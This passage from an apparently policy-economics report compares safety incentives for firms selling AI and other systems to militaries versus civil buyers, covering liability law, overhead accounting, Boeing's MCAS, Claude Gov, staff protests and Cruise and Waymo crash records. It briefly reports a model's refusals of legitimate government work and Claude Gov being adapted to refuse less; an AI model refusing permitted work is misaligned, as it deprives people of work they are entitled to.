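Certification is a second, harder step that gives the seller a presumption that the contractor defence applies. Victims can overcome the presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when giving the department information about the product. To certify a product, officials must find that it works as intended and is safe to use, and the seller has to supply safety and hazard analyses. A firm that never looked for defects would struggle to meet these requirements, so sellers must do more beforehand under the Act than under *Boyle*. The protection lowers the seller's *V*, but a significant change to the product can end the protection. A developer that updates its model often would have to keep the department informed or risk losing the cap.

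Small civil aircraft offer some evidence on how protecting manufacturers from lawsuits affects safety. A 1994 US law barred most lawsuits against their makers once an aircraft was 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), the economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared aircraft younger and older than 18 years and found that accidents became less likely after the protection began. Owners and pilots seem to have taken more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer.

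The study is good evidence about users, but it does not measure how carefully firms design new aircraft, because these aircraft had left the factory 18 years earlier. Armed forces might respond like the pilots and train their staff better if they knew a supplier would not pay. But they have less control over mistakes that come from a model's training, and soldiers cannot choose another product.

### Europe's AI Act

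The EU's AI Act, the main European law on the safety of AI systems, does not apply to systems that firms sell or customers use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (*Article 2*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The exemption depends on the system's purpose, not on who uses it, so a private contractor's system can be exempt and an army's payroll software may not be. One of the EU's reasons, given in *Recital 24* (also reproduced by Mishcon de Reya), is that it considers international law a better framework for military AI.

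A firm that sells one system to both an army and a hospital has to make it comply with the EU AI Act. If it sells an army-only system and a police force later uses it for ordinary crime, the Act applies to that use too. If an army adopts a civil product, the army's own use is exempt. This military exemption covers AI systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, so a laboratory that sells its model to the European public keeps its duties for that model regardless of how armies use it.

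The maximum fine for most breaches is €15 million or 3 per cent of a firm's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. On Palantir's 2025 revenue, 3 per cent would be about $134 million. The prospect of fines adds to *V* for the civil version only, and it will matter more once the Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect. A firm could limit its exposure by splitting its product in two, but it would then have to maintain both versions. If the versions continue to share code, civil rules will still affect the military one. The Atlantic Council's *Second order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (2025) calls the boundaries of such exemptions "porous" and raises concerns about the effect on defence. The overlap is mostly good for product safety, since a fault that the firm fixes for a hospital is also fixed in the army's version.

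The boundary is also unclear on the civil side. Justinas Lingevičius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, says in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Tech Policy Press) that the Act does not explicitly address dual-use systems and that some European firms sell to both armies and police. An analysis on Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholars, notes that national security, which is exempt from the Act, is hard to separate from public security, which is not. Surveillance towers on a border, for example, could fall under either category.

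### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets common rules for compensating people harmed by defective products. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Many guides give 9 December, the date before the EU corrected the text in May 2026. Product Law Perspective (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update can bring an older product under the new rules, which is likely to happen often with AI.

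Software now counts as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this caused the harm, but not that the firm was careless. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning after sale affects its safety. While a manufacturer controls updates, it is liable for defects they introduce and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

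A European firm gains much less from not knowing about a defect than an American contractor does. It can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but not because it failed to look. Victims can also prove their case more easily. If a firm fails to hand over relevant evidence when a court requires it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules raise both *V* and *d*.

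The Directive does not exclude military goods. It excludes only non-commercial open-source software and nuclear accidents that international treaties already cover. Diehl, for example, would face the same rules for a missile that injured its own crew as for a faulty water meter. Member states may not adopt looser rules unless the Directive allows it. However, the EU treaties let them protect essential security interests in the arms trade, and a government might try to rely on that.

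The Directive also has no equivalent of *Boyle*. A manufacturer is not liable for a defect that results from "compliance of the product with legal requirements", but an army's specification is a contract term and usually not a law. Component makers have a closer equivalent, a defence that applies if the defect comes from the larger product's design or from its manufacturer's instructions. A laboratory whose model runs inside another firm's targeting platform could use this defence. Otherwise, either firm may have to pay the victim in full and then settle the shares with the other.

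The Directive still has limited reach in war. It compensates only people, and only for certain kinds of harm, so an army cannot use it to claim for a wrecked drone. It also applies only to products supplied on the EU market, so a soldier hurt by a drone that a German firm had exported directly to Ukraine would probably have to rely on other law.

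## How a firm's military and civil products affect each other

If a firm sells the same code to armies and hospitals, a fault in it can bring civil lawsuits and fines as well as lost military orders. Safety work on that code therefore protects the firm's income from both markets. In the earlier illustration, a firm with a fixed-price contract skipped a $10 million test because it would have saved the firm only $6 million on average. If the test also protected a civil version with as much at stake, it would save $12 million on average, and the firm would run it.

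A fix to the military or civil version of a product does not always help the other, because the two may have less in common than their names suggest, and secrecy rules may prevent the firm from applying the fix to both. A firm can also have one customer pay for work that helps the other, as defence contractors do through overhead.

### Who pays for a shared safety team

A firm can charge the wages of an engineer who works on only one missile directly to that missile. Rent, senior managers' pay and the cost of a safety team that works on every product are overhead, which the firm must divide among its products by some rule. Defence contractors have traditionally divided most overhead in proportion to direct labour, meaning the wages they charge to particular products. If the government pays for a product according to its cost, it also pays that product's share of the overhead.

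Suppose a firm spends $30 million a year on a safety team, and cost-based military contracts account for 40 per cent of its direct labour. It therefore charges $12 million of the team's cost to the government and pays the other $18 million itself. The team is worth having if it saves the firm more than $18 million a year in expected losses. Without the military work, it would have to save more than $30 million. Taxpayers are thus helping to fund a safer product for civil customers.

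This assumes that the military price rises by the full $12 million. If it rises by only half that amount, the firm pays $24 million.

Allocating overhead in proportion to direct labour also gives the firm a reason to move work from one product to another. Rogerson (1992), in *Overhead Allocation and Incentives for Cost Minimization in Defense Procurement*, showed this with a simple example. A firm makes one military product and one civil product, each with $100 of direct labour. Each product carries half of the firm's $300 of overhead and so costs $250. The market sets the civil price, while the government pays whatever the military product costs. If the firm spends another $100 on unnecessary labour for the military product, that product has two-thirds of the labour and so carries two-thirds of the overhead, or $200. Its price rises from $250 to $400, so the firm receives an extra $150 for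 an extra $100 of spending.

In the notation used here, the firm's gain from charging one more dollar of labour to a product is

gain = *R* × (average *s* − *s*) − *s*

*R* is the overhead for each dollar of direct labour, which is 1.5 in the example before the firm wastes anything. The cost share *s* is 0 for the military product and 1 for the civil one, and the labour-weighted average is 0.5. The last term is the part of the dollar that the firm itself pays. The rest of the formula is what the firm gains or loses because the extra labour shifts overhead onto that product.

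The formula applies to useful work as well as waste. The table shows how an extra dollar of safety work would change the firm's profit in this example, before counting any failures the work prevents.

| How the firm charges the dollar | Government pays the military product's cost | Both products sell at market prices |
|---|---|---|
| Labour on the military product | Gains $0.75 | Loses $1 |
| Materials for the military product | Breaks even | Loses $1 |
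| Overhead | Loses $0.50 | Loses $1 |
| Labour on the civil product | Loses $1.75 | Loses $1 |

A firm in this position would rather pay people to test the military product than the civil one, even if the civil one needed it more. Rogerson was writing about production, and predicted that firms would use too little automation and too few subcontractors on work whose price follows cost, and too much of both on their other work. If the same holds for testing, the military version would get more human testers than it needs and the civil version would get more automated checks.

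Rogerson estimated from the accounts of four large aerospace contractors that an extra dollar of labour on a well-funded contract without competition brought in between $1.20 and $1.44. This is a much stronger incentive to spend than the profit percentages in the Pentagon's pricing rules, which he thought added 2 cents at most. The figures measure what firms stood to gain and do not prove that they padded their labour. Auditors would find such padding hard to detect, because the firm really does spend the money and predicts its costs truthfully.

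He also argued that competition affects *s* more than the type of contract does. To win a programme, firms sometimes accept a cost-plus contract whose spending limit is below what they expect to spend. They may then have to pay for an extra dollar of testing themselves. With a fixed-price contract for the tenth yearly lot of a missile that has no rival, a firm may recover almost the whole dollar through the price of later lots.

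### Research that the company chooses

Contractors can also charge some of the cost of their own research to government contracts as overhead. The Pentagon calls this work independent research and development. The company picks the projects and pays for them at first, and no contract requires them. A safety team's research on how its models fail could qualify if it were relevant enough to the military.

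Lichtenberg (1988), in *Government Subsidies to Private Military R&D Investment*, studied how much of their research spending defence contractors recovered from the government. In the 1980s the Pentagon and each large contractor agreed a yearly ceiling on the research costs that the firm could recover. Nearly every firm spent more than its ceiling. In 1986 the firms spent $5.0 billion in total on such research, against ceilings of $3.5 billion. A firm over its ceiling recovered nothing more that year if it spent more, so the subsidy on extra research appeared to be zero.

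But the ceilings on what the Pentagon repaid for research depended on what the firm had spent before. Using data on about 275 contractors for 1985 and 1986, Lichtenberg estimated how far a lasting rise in research spending eventually raised the ceiling, then multiplied the result by the Pentagon's share of the contractors' sales, about 70 per cent. By this estimate, the government eventually paid about 37 per cent of any lasting increase in research spending, or 41 per cent including the cost of preparing bids, which the Pentagon repaid in a similar way. The federal tax credit for research, which was also open to civil firms, was worth only 7 to 8 per cent.

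The subsidy made military research cheaper for a firm than civil research, and Lichtenberg warned that firms might therefore do less civil work if researchers were scarce. Later evidence makes that less likely for research as a whole. According to ITIF (2019), a Washington think tank, the economists Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen found that a 10 per cent rise in public spending on defence research raises private research spending by 4.3 per cent. Neither study separates safety research from other research, and a firm that does more research overall may still do little on safety.

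Lichtenberg's figures reflect rules that have since changed. Congress removed the ceilings during the 1990s, so contractors can now generally charge reasonable research costs to overhead if the research might interest the Pentagon. The share of those costs that a firm recovers still depends on how much of its work is priced on the basis of cost.

### When the military buys on commercial terms

In most of the AI deals described so far, the seller recovers none of the cost this way. Palantir sells Maven licences at commercial prices, and the four laboratories receive fixed amounts for their prototypes. The Pentagon does not calculate either payment from the seller's accounts, so the right-hand column of the table applies, and the firm with the $30 million safety team pays the full $30 million itself.

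Military sales bring in money that could pay for a safety team. But unless the buyer asks for evidence of safety work before signing the contract, the firm receives that money with or without the team, so the sales don't make the team a better investment.

Commercial terms have an advantage for the taxpayer, because a firm whose prices don't depend on its costs gains nothing by padding its labour. But they also end the Pentagon's automatic contribution to safety work that protects everyone. The Pentagon could replace this by paying for particular tests, though the recent exemptions from its cost rules make such contracts harder to write.

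Cost-based payment would not help the laboratories much. If military work accounted for one-thousandth of a laboratory's direct labour, the government's share of the $30 million safety team would be $30,000. Overhead matters more to a firm like RTX, which earns large sums in both markets, than to Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Boeing's two versions of MCAS

The military and civil versions of a product can differ in design. The best-documented example is Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that contained no AI but could move an aircraft's control surfaces without a command from the pilot. Boeing installed one version in the Air Force's KC-46 tanker and another in the 737 MAX airliner.

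The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which could push its nose up too far in some manoeuvres. An aircraft stalls if its wing meets the air at too steep an angle. MCAS read this angle, called the angle of attack, from a sensor on the outside of the aircraft. When the angle was too steep, the software tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

The fullest public account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which followed an 18-month investigation and compares the two versions.

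| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors that MCAS relied on | At least two | One |
| Movement of the stabiliser | Once per activation | Repeated |
| Power to push the nose down | Limited | Up to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement at a time |
| How pilots could stop it | Pull back on the control column | Carry out an emergency procedure for a runaway stabiliser |

The committee took the tanker's details from an Air Force factsheet and press reports, but an international panel of aviation regulators had separately found "important differences in function and implementation" between the two versions. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Democratic staff wrote it, but much of the evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and test records.

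On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia set off MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots struggled to keep the nose up. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 MCAS pushed an Ethiopian Airlines flight into a dive in much the same way, and 157 people died.

Boeing first designed the MAX version of MCAS to work only at higher speeds, in conditions that airliners rarely meet, and to move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the MAX, test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS work at those speeds and move the stabiliser four times as far.

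In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in internal documents but did not tell the FAA. In December 2015, a Boeing employee who did certification work on the FAA's behalf asked whether MCAS was vulnerable if one sensor failed, but the aircraft still went into service with MCAS relying on a single sensor.

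### A promise to Southwest Airlines

The Air Force hired Boeing to develop the tanker on fixed-price terms with a ceiling, and Boeing paid heavily for the overruns. Airlines also paid agreed prices, so Boeing bore most or all of the cost of extra safety work on both aircraft. The contracts therefore do not support the explanation that the tanker was safer because the military pays for safety and airlines do not.

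The customers' requirements differed more. The Air Force bought the tanker under a detailed specification, and to meet it Boeing had already had to separate the aircraft's backup wiring at its own expense. The specification may also explain the second sensor, but the committee gives no reason for the difference, and Boeing's tanker engineers may simply have been more cautious.

Airlines wanted a new aircraft that their pilots could fly with almost no new training. Simulators for the 737 MAX were scarce, and an airline that had to train thousands of pilots in them would have struggled to use its new aircraft. Boeing therefore aimed for the FAA's Level B training, which pilots can do with lectures or on a computer.

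In December 2011 Boeing put this aim into a contract with Southwest Airlines, the first US buyer. If Southwest's pilots could not switch freely between the older 737 and the MAX, Boeing would pay the airline $1 million for every MAX it delivered. Boeing would also cover some training costs if the FAA required a simulator or more than 10 hours of instruction. The committee put the possible bill at nearly $400 million. That figure seems to count 34 aircraft already delivered, 246 on order and 115 that Southwest had only an option to buy. Without the options it would be $280 million.

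The clause made it expensive for Boeing to draw attention to a safety feature. If describing MCAS as a new system raised the chance of a simulator requirement by 10 percentage points, Boeing's expected cost from this one customer would have risen by $28 million to $40 million. In 2013 Boeing employees met to discuss the problem and noted that if they presented MCAS as new, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an older system called Speed Trim.

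On 30 March 2016, about three hours after the managers approved the more powerful MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let Boeing leave the system out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it, and in 2022 a jury acquitted him of fraud. Boeing says that it told regulators about the wider operating range many times and that FAA staff saw the final version in flight tests.

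No document shows that Boeing used a single sensor because of the Southwest clause. The programme's two most senior managers told investigators that they were largely unaware of the contract. But they knew about the training goal, and in May 2013 one of them listed adding MCAS as a risk to it. The committee also found that Boeing rejected another safety feature, a backup way of calculating airspeed, partly because of cost and the possible need for simulator training.

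According to *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020), the crashes cost Boeing billions of dollars, far more than it could have owed Southwest. If a crash would cost Boeing $10 billion, a $40 million bill was worth paying to cut the chance of one by as little as 0.4 percentage points. *V* was high, and so was *d*, because airliner crashes never go unnoticed. Boeing therefore had a strong financial reason to make MCAS safe, but its engineers thought the risk was small because they had assumed that pilots would react within seconds. The prospect of a large loss does not protect the public from a danger that the firm has underestimated.

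Boeing's experience with MCAS on the tanker did not make the MAX version safe, and the shared name may have made matters worse. The regulators' panel thought the FAA should have treated the MAX version as new because it differed so much from the tanker's. The FAA wrote 88 papers on particular issues with the aircraft, none of them about MCAS. By November 2016 it had also handed 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing.

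### Claude Gov as an adapted model

The same mistake is possible with AI models that a laboratory adapts for a government. Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025 and said that the models refuse less often when working with classified material, understand military and intelligence documents better, and are stronger in languages that matter to national security agencies. It also said they had gone through the same safety testing as its other models.

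That testing is useful evidence about what the versions share, but it cannot establish how the adapted model behaves in classified work, where Anthropic deliberately changed its behaviour. Anthropic publishes long reports, called system cards, on its tests of its main civil models for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour. It does not appear to have published one for Claude Gov, so outsiders cannot compare the two.

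Accounts of Claude Gov's safeguards disagree. In March 2026 the blogger thezvi (2026) wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that it still refused some requests and was not a "helpful only" model (one trained without refusals). He also wrote that its filters could block requests and that Anthropic's on-site engineers could monitor what users asked. The California court later found that neither was possible. The court's account is safer to believe because the court had evidence from both sides, while thezvi relied partly on private sources and acknowledged that they might be wrong.

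The accounts agree more about refusals. When thezvi wrote, nobody had publicly complained that Claude Gov refused legitimate work. The refusals that the government later used against Anthropic came from the commercial version, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. This suggests that the adaptation did what military users wanted, but it does not show how often Claude Gov helps with requests it should refuse, since users rarely complain about that.

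Boeing gave the tanker the more restrained version of its software, whereas Anthropic gave the military the less restrained version of its model. In both cases, the difference seems to reflect what the customer wanted more than which market it belonged to. The risk also depends on how much control the software has. The 2016 redesign made MCAS far more powerful after Boeing had begun describing it to regulators as a minor addition. An AI model can similarly gain power without being changed, if a platform that used it to summarise reports starts letting it send instructions to other systems. Tests of its summaries would then be a poor guide to the risk.

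### What cannot flow back

If military users find a fault in Claude Gov that also exists in the civil version, fixing it could help both military and civil customers, but secrecy often prevents the fix. Staff need security clearance to see classified information, and may not share it with colleagues who aren't cleared. Suppose a model misreads a certain kind of radio message, and the only examples are secret intercepts. The cleared engineers may know exactly what went wrong but be unable to show the examples to the people who train the next model. They might describe the fault in general terms, if an official agrees that the description is not secret.

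The model can also become secret. A language model may repeat parts of the documents it learned from, so if a laboratory trains one further on classified reports, the government is likely to keep the resulting weights, and any improvements in them, on classified networks.

Export rules also affect unclassified work. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military equipment, the software for it and much of the technical information behind it. A firm needs permission to send any of this abroad, and showing controlled technical information to a foreign citizen inside the United States normally counts as an export. AI laboratories employ many researchers from other countries, so a laboratory that improved a model's target recognition for a weapon might have to keep the details from some of its staff.

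In 2006 Boeing agreed to pay $15 million to settle State Department charges that it had exported dozens of airliners containing a small motion sensor without the arms licence the sensor required. The same type of sensor helped to guide the Maverick missile. The charges did not concern the sensor's safety. Such cases give firms good reason to keep military designs out of their civil products, including designs that would make those products safer.

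The barriers also limit the benefit of shared safety work. In the example at the start of this section, a test that protected both versions saved the firm $12 million. If the military and civil versions differ so much that the test covers only one, or if the firm isn't allowed to use the results from one in the other, the test saves only $6 million and the firm skips it.

Governments can choose to share useful knowledge from classified work. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, tested in a classified setting whether Claude would give dangerous help with nuclear weapons. It then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company could use outside that setting. Anthropic used the list to build a filter for the civil version, and said in August 2025 that in early tests the filter told worrying conversations from harmless ones 96 per cent of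 the time. The same agency issued stop-work orders during the dispute with Anthropic in February 2026. That dispute over military terms may therefore also have deprived the public of some help with civil safety.

### Staff protests

Employees move between a firm's military and civil sides more easily than designs do, and they can object to one while working on the other. The best-known protest was at Google, which in 2017 began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, the forerunner of the Maven Smart System. In the spring of 2018 several thousand employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the work, and about a dozen resigned.

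In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. A few days later it published AI principles that ruled out using AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. That October it dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles.

Google gave up little current income when it decided not to renew its Maven contract. Leaked emails suggested that it hoped the work would grow to about $250 million a year, less than 0.2 per cent of its parent company's 2018 revenue. Losing staff could have cost more. If replacing an engineer cost $500,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, a dozen resignations would cost $6 million, but 400 would cost $200 million, probably far more than a year's profit on Maven. The protest letter signed by thousands of employees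 could therefore matter more than the few resignations, because it raised the possibility that many more people would leave.

Microsoft did not give way in 2019 when employees asked it to cancel the Army's headset contract, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly defended the contract. Google later became less willing to compromise. In 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles and argued that democracies should lead in developing AI.

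Staff again tried to limit their companies' military work in 2026. In February, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking their own companies to hold to the same two limits. OpenAI still signed its agreement for classified networks, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics hardware work, resigned in protest. In April, hundreds of Google employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work, but Google signed an agreement for it that month.

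Google employees' protest against Project Maven succeeded in 2018, but later employee protests mostly failed. In 2018 Google had less at stake, and no rival laboratory was about to take the work with an equally good model. The protest changed who worked on Maven but did not stop the project. The protests also concerned limits on use, so a firm could meet every demand without making its systems more reliable. If the people who resign are those most worried about harm, the teams that remain may be less likely to report a defect.

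### What recruits and civil customers do

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed 160 AI professionals in the United States for a 2020 report. Most were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, so the protests may not represent the views of most AI specialists. The sample was small, however, and opinion may have changed since language models entered military targeting. No public data show whether laboratories with military contracts now find it harder to recruit.

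Civil customers could matter more to a laboratory's decisions than military ones, because they bring in nearly all of its revenue. If a laboratory earned $30 billion a year from civil customers, and a military failure drove away a thousandth of that revenue, it would lose $30 million a year, fifteen times the $2 million that the Pentagon committed to Anthropic at signing. Reputation could therefore give a laboratory a much stronger reason than the contract does to make its military version safe, provided that customers hear about the failure.

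The evidence that customers respond is mostly about consumers and covers only a short time. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US users removed the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as usual on the day after OpenAI announced its agreement. Users lose no money by deleting a free app, and a one-day jump does not show how many paying subscribers left for good. The users were also reacting to the terms of a contract, not to a failure.

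Business customers seem to mind a supplier's military work less. The companies that wrote to Anthropic were worried mainly about whether they could keep using Claude under the Pentagon's label. Palantir is better known for military work than any of the laboratories, yet its US commercial revenue more than doubled in the year to the last quarter of 2025. Its business customers may approve of the military work, or may not care as long as the software is useful. They have not had to respond to a publicly confirmed Maven error that killed civilians.

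## What firms with only commercial customers face

A firm that sells only to companies and the public pays the whole cost of an unplanned test, because it has no government contract to reimburse part of it. Its share of the cost, *s*, is 1, as under a fixed-price contract. But it can run the test without an official's approval.

Whether the firm gains by testing therefore depends on *d* and *V*, which are influenced by many people rather than one buyer. Customers can leave, often at the end of the month. People injured by the product can sue, and the firm cannot use the defence that protects military suppliers whose design the government approved. Insurers can charge more or refuse cover, and regulators can withdraw a permit. These responses make a failure more expensive only if somebody notices it. Public incident reports help because they alert customers, lawyers, insurers and regulators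 at the same time.

Driverless cars are the closest comparison with military AI because they are autonomous machines that can kill people. Firms have developed them for civil customers.

### How Cruise lost its permit

Late on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

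Cruise's staff met officials the next day. Cruise later said it had shown them the full video, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the video it saw had ended at the first stop and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country and recalled 950 of them to change the software.

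Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and in January 2024 the firm reported that it had not found an intention to deceive. It said staff had meant to rely on the video to show officials what happened, but a bad internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it, and staff had not told them about the dragging. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. It had already agreed to pay $112,500 to a second California regulator and $1.5 million to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

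These penalties total about $2.1 million, far less than what Cruise lost along with its permit. Its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine other executives and laid off about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Cruise had been losing well over $1 billion a year before the crash, so General Motors might have given up anyway. But Cruise's main rival, Waymo, had kept expanding while Cruise's cars were off the road.

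In the earlier example of a defect found before a production decision, silence was cheaper for the navigation firm if the chance of discovery was below about 38 per cent. Cruise had almost no chance of keeping the dragging secret, since the victim, the firefighters who freed her and the car's camera footage could all reveal it. Whatever its staff intended, Cruise stood to lose far more by omitting the dragging than by disclosing it. As with the 737 MAX, the prospect of a large loss did not prevent the mistake.

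### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes its crash rates for these areas next to an estimated rate for human drivers.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
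|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, regardless of fault. For human drivers, it divides the crashes police recorded by the miles people drove. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues limited the human figures to the same kinds of vehicle, road and place. Waymo then weights the human rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because some streets are much more dangerous than others. The human injury rate it uses for San Francisco is more than three times the one for Phoenix.

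Waymo also raises the human injury rate, which favours Waymo in the comparison, because NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo would have about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes instead of 82. The correction is reasonable, though the national figure may not fit these cities. Waymo does not correct the rates for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

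The figure for serious crashes is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. That gap is far too large to be chance, but little can be concluded about deaths alone, because American drivers kill roughly one person per 80 million miles and would have caused only three or four deaths over this distance.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has also compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. Its researchers read the federal crash reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, about 22 per cent of the total. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes per mile. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports 81 per cent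 fewer crashes with injuries, close to Waymo's own figure. The results varied widely by city, from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The study is only partly independent, because the researchers had to take the mileage from Waymo.

Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think the gap between Waymo and that average mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. This weakens the claim that Waymo's software drives better than a person in an equally modern car, but pedestrians are just as safe whichever part of the car stops it. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes the stronger objection that accident totals like these can serve as publicity and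 play down rare and strange failures.

Some failures of this kind came to light in November 2026. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that it also recalled its cars over closed lanes, although it had no fix ready. Waymo said nobody had been hurt. The problem could not have shown up in the published rates, because the comparison leaves out freeways and counts only crashes.

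California limited Waymo's business before anyone was hurt, although Waymo had the best safety record in its industry. The Air Force, by contrast, kept accepting KC-46 tankers whose cameras it knew to be faulty. One reason for the difference is that the Air Force needed tankers, while California does not need Waymo's cars.

### The federal crash-reporting rule

Most of this evidence exists because of a 2021 federal order, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. It requires the companies it names to report a serious crash if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of it. A crash qualifies if, for example, it killed someone, put somebody in hospital, hit a pedestrian, set off an airbag or did enough damage to property. Since June 2025, firms have had five days to report the most severe crashes and have reported the rest monthly.

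A firm must report a crash even if it has not confirmed what happened or disagrees with the claim, so it cannot wait until it has investigated. NHTSA publishes the reports with the firm's name, the car model and the month. The firm can ask NHTSA to keep some details confidential, including the written account of the crash.

The order does not require firms to report how far their cars drove. Outsiders can therefore calculate a crash rate for Waymo, which volunteers its mileage, but not for firms that keep theirs private. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that, as a result, there is no common yardstick for the companies' safety claims.

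The rule has another weakness for cars that assist a driver rather than replace one. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars automatically send back crash data may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. A firm can therefore look safer by monitoring its cars less, much as the navigation firm did best by never looking for its defect.

The rules are still changing. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) says the Trump administration is working on requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. NHTSA has also proposed extending and modifying the reporting order. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory incident reports essential to its work.

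The order does not apply to government entities, and the Pentagon has no public equivalent for its own autonomous systems. The armed services publish investigations of some serious accidents, including drone crashes. But nobody outside the military can find out how many times drone boats have stopped obeying commands, in how many hours at sea, or how often targeting software has picked the wrong vehicle. The public learned of the trouble with Anduril's drone boats only through a leak.

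Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy who knows which conditions make a drone fail can try to create them. That is a good reason to hide the conditions of each failure, but a weaker reason to hide the yearly total of failures. Without totals, nobody outside government can calculate anything like Waymo's crash rates for a military system. The lack of publicly reported failures is therefore not evidence that military AI is either safer or more dangerous than robotaxis.

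### Do commercial buyers reward safety?

A market rewards safety if buyers would suffer from a failure and can tell a safe product from a dangerous one. Robotaxi passengers largely meet both conditions, since they sit in the car and newspapers report the crashes, but buyers of other AI products may not.

CNAS expects business buyers to be cautious, partly because a failure could harm them. A power company that lets an AI system run its equipment could face lawsuits and public anger if the system fails. It also has IT staff who might notice odd behaviour. Since many in the industry expect businesses to become the largest market, CNAS thinks AI companies could compete to show that their models are reliable. It expects less caution from consumers, who may worry about thieves taking their own data but care little whether the same product makes cyberattacks on others easier.

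These are reasoned expectations, based partly on interviews, and CNAS has no sales figures to show that safer models win customers. It also gives a reason to doubt that they do. Laboratories publish system cards for their models, but each writes them differently and mainly for other developers, so a hospital would struggle to use them to compare two chatbots. Businesses may therefore buy riskier AI than they intend to, or none at all.

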